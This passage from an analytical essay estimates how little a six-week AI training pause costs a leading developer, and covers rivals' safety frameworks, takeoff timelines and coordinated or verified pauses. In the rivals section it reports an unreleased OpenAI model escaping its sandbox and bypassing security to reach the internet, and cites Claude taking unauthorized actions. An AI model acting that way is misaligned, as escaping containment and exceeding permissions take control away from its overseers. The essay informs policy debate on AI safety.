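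The delay shrinks because Anthropic postponed a training run and kept doing research. Its staff can still test new methods with the AI they already have, and some of the computers meant for pretraining may be free for experiments. When the run starts in January, it can include what they learned in the meantime. The company still loses six weeks of help from the new model.

A simple formula shows how little that can be. Suppose the new model would let the company do research *g* times as fast as the old one does. If the company gets the new model *d* days late, it reaches every later milestone late by

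*d* × (1 − 1/*g*) days

because it made some progress during the wait anyway. For a wait of 42 days:

| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old | Later milestones slip by |
|---|---|
| 1.05 times | 2 days |
| 1.08 times | 3 days |
| 1.5 times | 14 days |
| 2 times | 21 days |
| 10 times | 38 days |

The AI Futures Project's model has many more parts than this formula, but its answer matches what the formula gives for a new AI model that makes research 5% to 8% faster. The formula leaves out that moving 100 people to safety work slows research further, while six weeks of new ideas may make the January model better than the November one would have been. If the postponed model were the first to have some dangerous ability, that ability would arrive nearly six weeks late.

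The 14-day wait has more effect than the six-week delay if a company applies it to every new model throughout takeoff. Lifland estimated that it would then postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates generously assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers each small improvement to a model.

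Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's latest takeoff model to look further ahead, to superintelligence. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. In both cases, research continued with the best AI model the company was already allowed to use, which was only slightly worse than the one being held back.

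A repeated two-week wait has a larger effect as progress speeds up, because the model a developer is permitted to use falls further behind the newest one. If capability doubles every year, a two-week-old model can do 97% as much work as the newest. If it doubles every month, the figure is 72%, and if it doubles every week, 25%. A single pause before takeoff does not have this growing effect later.

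Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two". If Gould and Bostock's result scaled proportionally, gaining one year would require waiting nearly six months after every new model. The wait would probably have to be longer, since in their results each extra day of waiting gained less time than the one before.

If the pause sets Anthropic back only three days, the company still has nearly all of its lead to use later. In those six weeks, 100 people working on safety do more than 11 person-years of work. The value of the pause therefore comes mostly from that work, and hardly at all from delaying dangerous AI.

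Security work might lengthen a developer's expected lead. Suppose a company is 12 weeks ahead, but there is a 40% chance that someone steals its model and erases the lead. Its expected lead is then about seven weeks. If better security halves the risk of theft and delays the company by three days, the expected lead rises to about nine weeks, but if the delay is six weeks, it falls to less than five.

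### What the rivals did

OpenAI had already slowed down. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that it had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment used for testing. OpenAI later said that in September it had delayed training of its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security measures to reach the internet. According to 第一财经, the company said this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had argued in September that slowing down was worth it despite the disadvantage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026).

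On the day of Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that they proposed shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models and limits that would change over time on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. They did not propose a waiting period like Amodei's.

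Google seemed to be speeding up. The day before, the Financial Times had reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the new head of Google DeepMind, partly attributed Gemini's recent gains and faster releases to progress in recursive self-improvement. 凤凰网's *美国巨头“摔杯为号”！同意推迟模型训练，人类应该拿回AI的控制权了* (2026) relays the story.

In September, the Chinese business columnist 杜 (2026), in *AI巨头放缓先进模型开发“虚与实*, had argued that slowing down suited Anthropic and OpenAI financially. Training bigger models is expensive and brings diminishing returns, and a company whose growth is slowing can tell investors that it is being responsible. Investors may think a company that slows alone is falling behind, but this matters less if several slow together. 杜 expected Google, Meta and the Chinese developers to keep going. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news of the delay.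 One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not think that a six-week delay would ruin the company.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. Some frameworks let a company take fewer precautions if its competitors are careless. Companies revise the frameworks often, so what one requires can depend on the date of the version.

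OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must confirm the release, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly announce the change, and still keep stronger safeguards than the other developer.

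Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy long had a similar clause in a footnote. If a rival passed a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, reasoning that this would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The February 2026 version went further by dropping the general promise to hold back models until Anthropic had adequate safeguards, and by separating what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promised to delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

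Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 describes its measures as recommendations for the whole industry. The company reasoned that the measures would protect society only if all the relevant developers adopted them, so its own decision to adopt them might depend on what others did.

These clauses affect a race differently. Under OpenAI's, one careless developer can lower everyone's standards, but each company that follows the rule keeps its standards slightly above those of its least careful rival. Under Google DeepMind's, several willing companies could each wait for another to go first. Anthropic's 2026 version makes delay depend on having a lead, which is sensible if only a leader can wait without falling behind. But when three companies are a few weeks apart and keep their best models private, each can honestly doubt that it is the leader.

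All three companies also take their rivals' behaviour as given, as Tan's model does. Anthropic's delay in November suggests that a company may do more than this reasoning requires. Amodei announced the delay while saying that American companies were rarely more than a few months apart.

### Cheap before takeoff

OpenAI survived its pause, and in December Häggström still described it as Anthropic's main competitor. Anthropic had not finished its own delay by then, but nothing suggested that six weeks would stop it from competing. So delay is clearly not always fatal in a competitive market, even for a company with a close rival.

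But neither company paused under the conditions that worried Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Nobody had crossed the threshold in November 2026, so no rival could use those weeks to take over the world. Stopping all work for six weeks would be fatal for a company that was about to cross the threshold with a four-week lead, if its rival needed only one week after crossing to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

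The period in which a leading developer loses little by delaying may be short. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. They now expect AI that can replace a company's whole research staff to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows down. As each new model speeds up research more than the last, the time lost to a six-week pause moves down the table, from a few days towards the full six weeks.

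A developer therefore has to choose when to pause. Pausing now would do little harm to its lead, but researchers have only today's models to study. Thousands of AIs working as researchers might get far more done in a pause during takeoff, though the developer could lose its whole lead. The argument for waiting assumes that people can trust those AIs with safety research, and that the company will recognise the right moment and be willing to stop when its rivals are closest to overwhelming it. The committee in *AI 2027* faces this decision, and in one ending it makes the wrong choice.

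### Sharing the delay

RogerDearnaley thought OpenAI had slowed down that autumn by about as much as Anthropic planned to. If so, the gap between the two companies ended up about the same as if neither had paused, although they had made no agreement.

With an agreement, a developer can count on this in advance. The lead that limits its delay is then its lead over the nearest developer *outside* the agreement. Suppose a company is two months ahead of its closest American rival and eight months ahead of the best Chinese developer:

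| Who agrees to wait | Nearest developer still racing | How long the leader can wait and stay ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else | The American rival | Up to 2 months |
| All the leading American companies | The Chinese developer | Up to 8 months |
| The American and Chinese developers | Whoever comes next | Until that developer catches up or the agreement fails |

Amodei's proposed law would mainly extend the wait to all American companies. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him that the American lead over China leaves room for reasonable precautions, and that the United States has other ways to hold China back. Lifland doubts that the lead is nearly enough. He thinks learning to align superintelligence with high confidence will take many years, so the risk cannot become very small unless China slows down too. They disagree mostly about how long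 the safety work will take. An American law might be sufficient if the work takes eight months, but no existing lead is close to the length needed if it takes ten years.

Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. He would then negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume research, but go only as fast as needed to stay ahead. In July his colleagues had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues at MIRI propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to restrict large training runs and dangerous AI research, while letting people keep using today's safe systems.

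In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies say that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone together. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman had talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, though agreement might be hard to reach. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism". The word "lawful" matters because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree among themselves to hold back their products.

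A shared delay preserves the leader's lead if all developers pause for the same length of time, but not if they agree on a ceiling, a level of capability that nobody may pass until safety methods improve. Under a ceiling, only the leader has to stop at first. The others keep working until they reach it too, and when it rises they all start from the same level. OpenAI's proposed limits might work this way. A leader that wants to stay ahead would prefer equal pauses, while a follower would have more reason to agree to a ceiling.

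Cheating also becomes more tempting as the delay gets longer. A developer that secretly keeps working through a two-year halt could come out two years ahead, far more than any leading company's advantage in 2026. Scher and colleagues make verification central to their proposal because the parties don't trust one another. Inspectors would have to catch a cheat before it could use what it had built. Monthly inspections would leave other countries most of a year to respond if an AI needs a year after the threshold to give its owner a decisive advantage, but if it needs only a week, the cheat could win between inspections.
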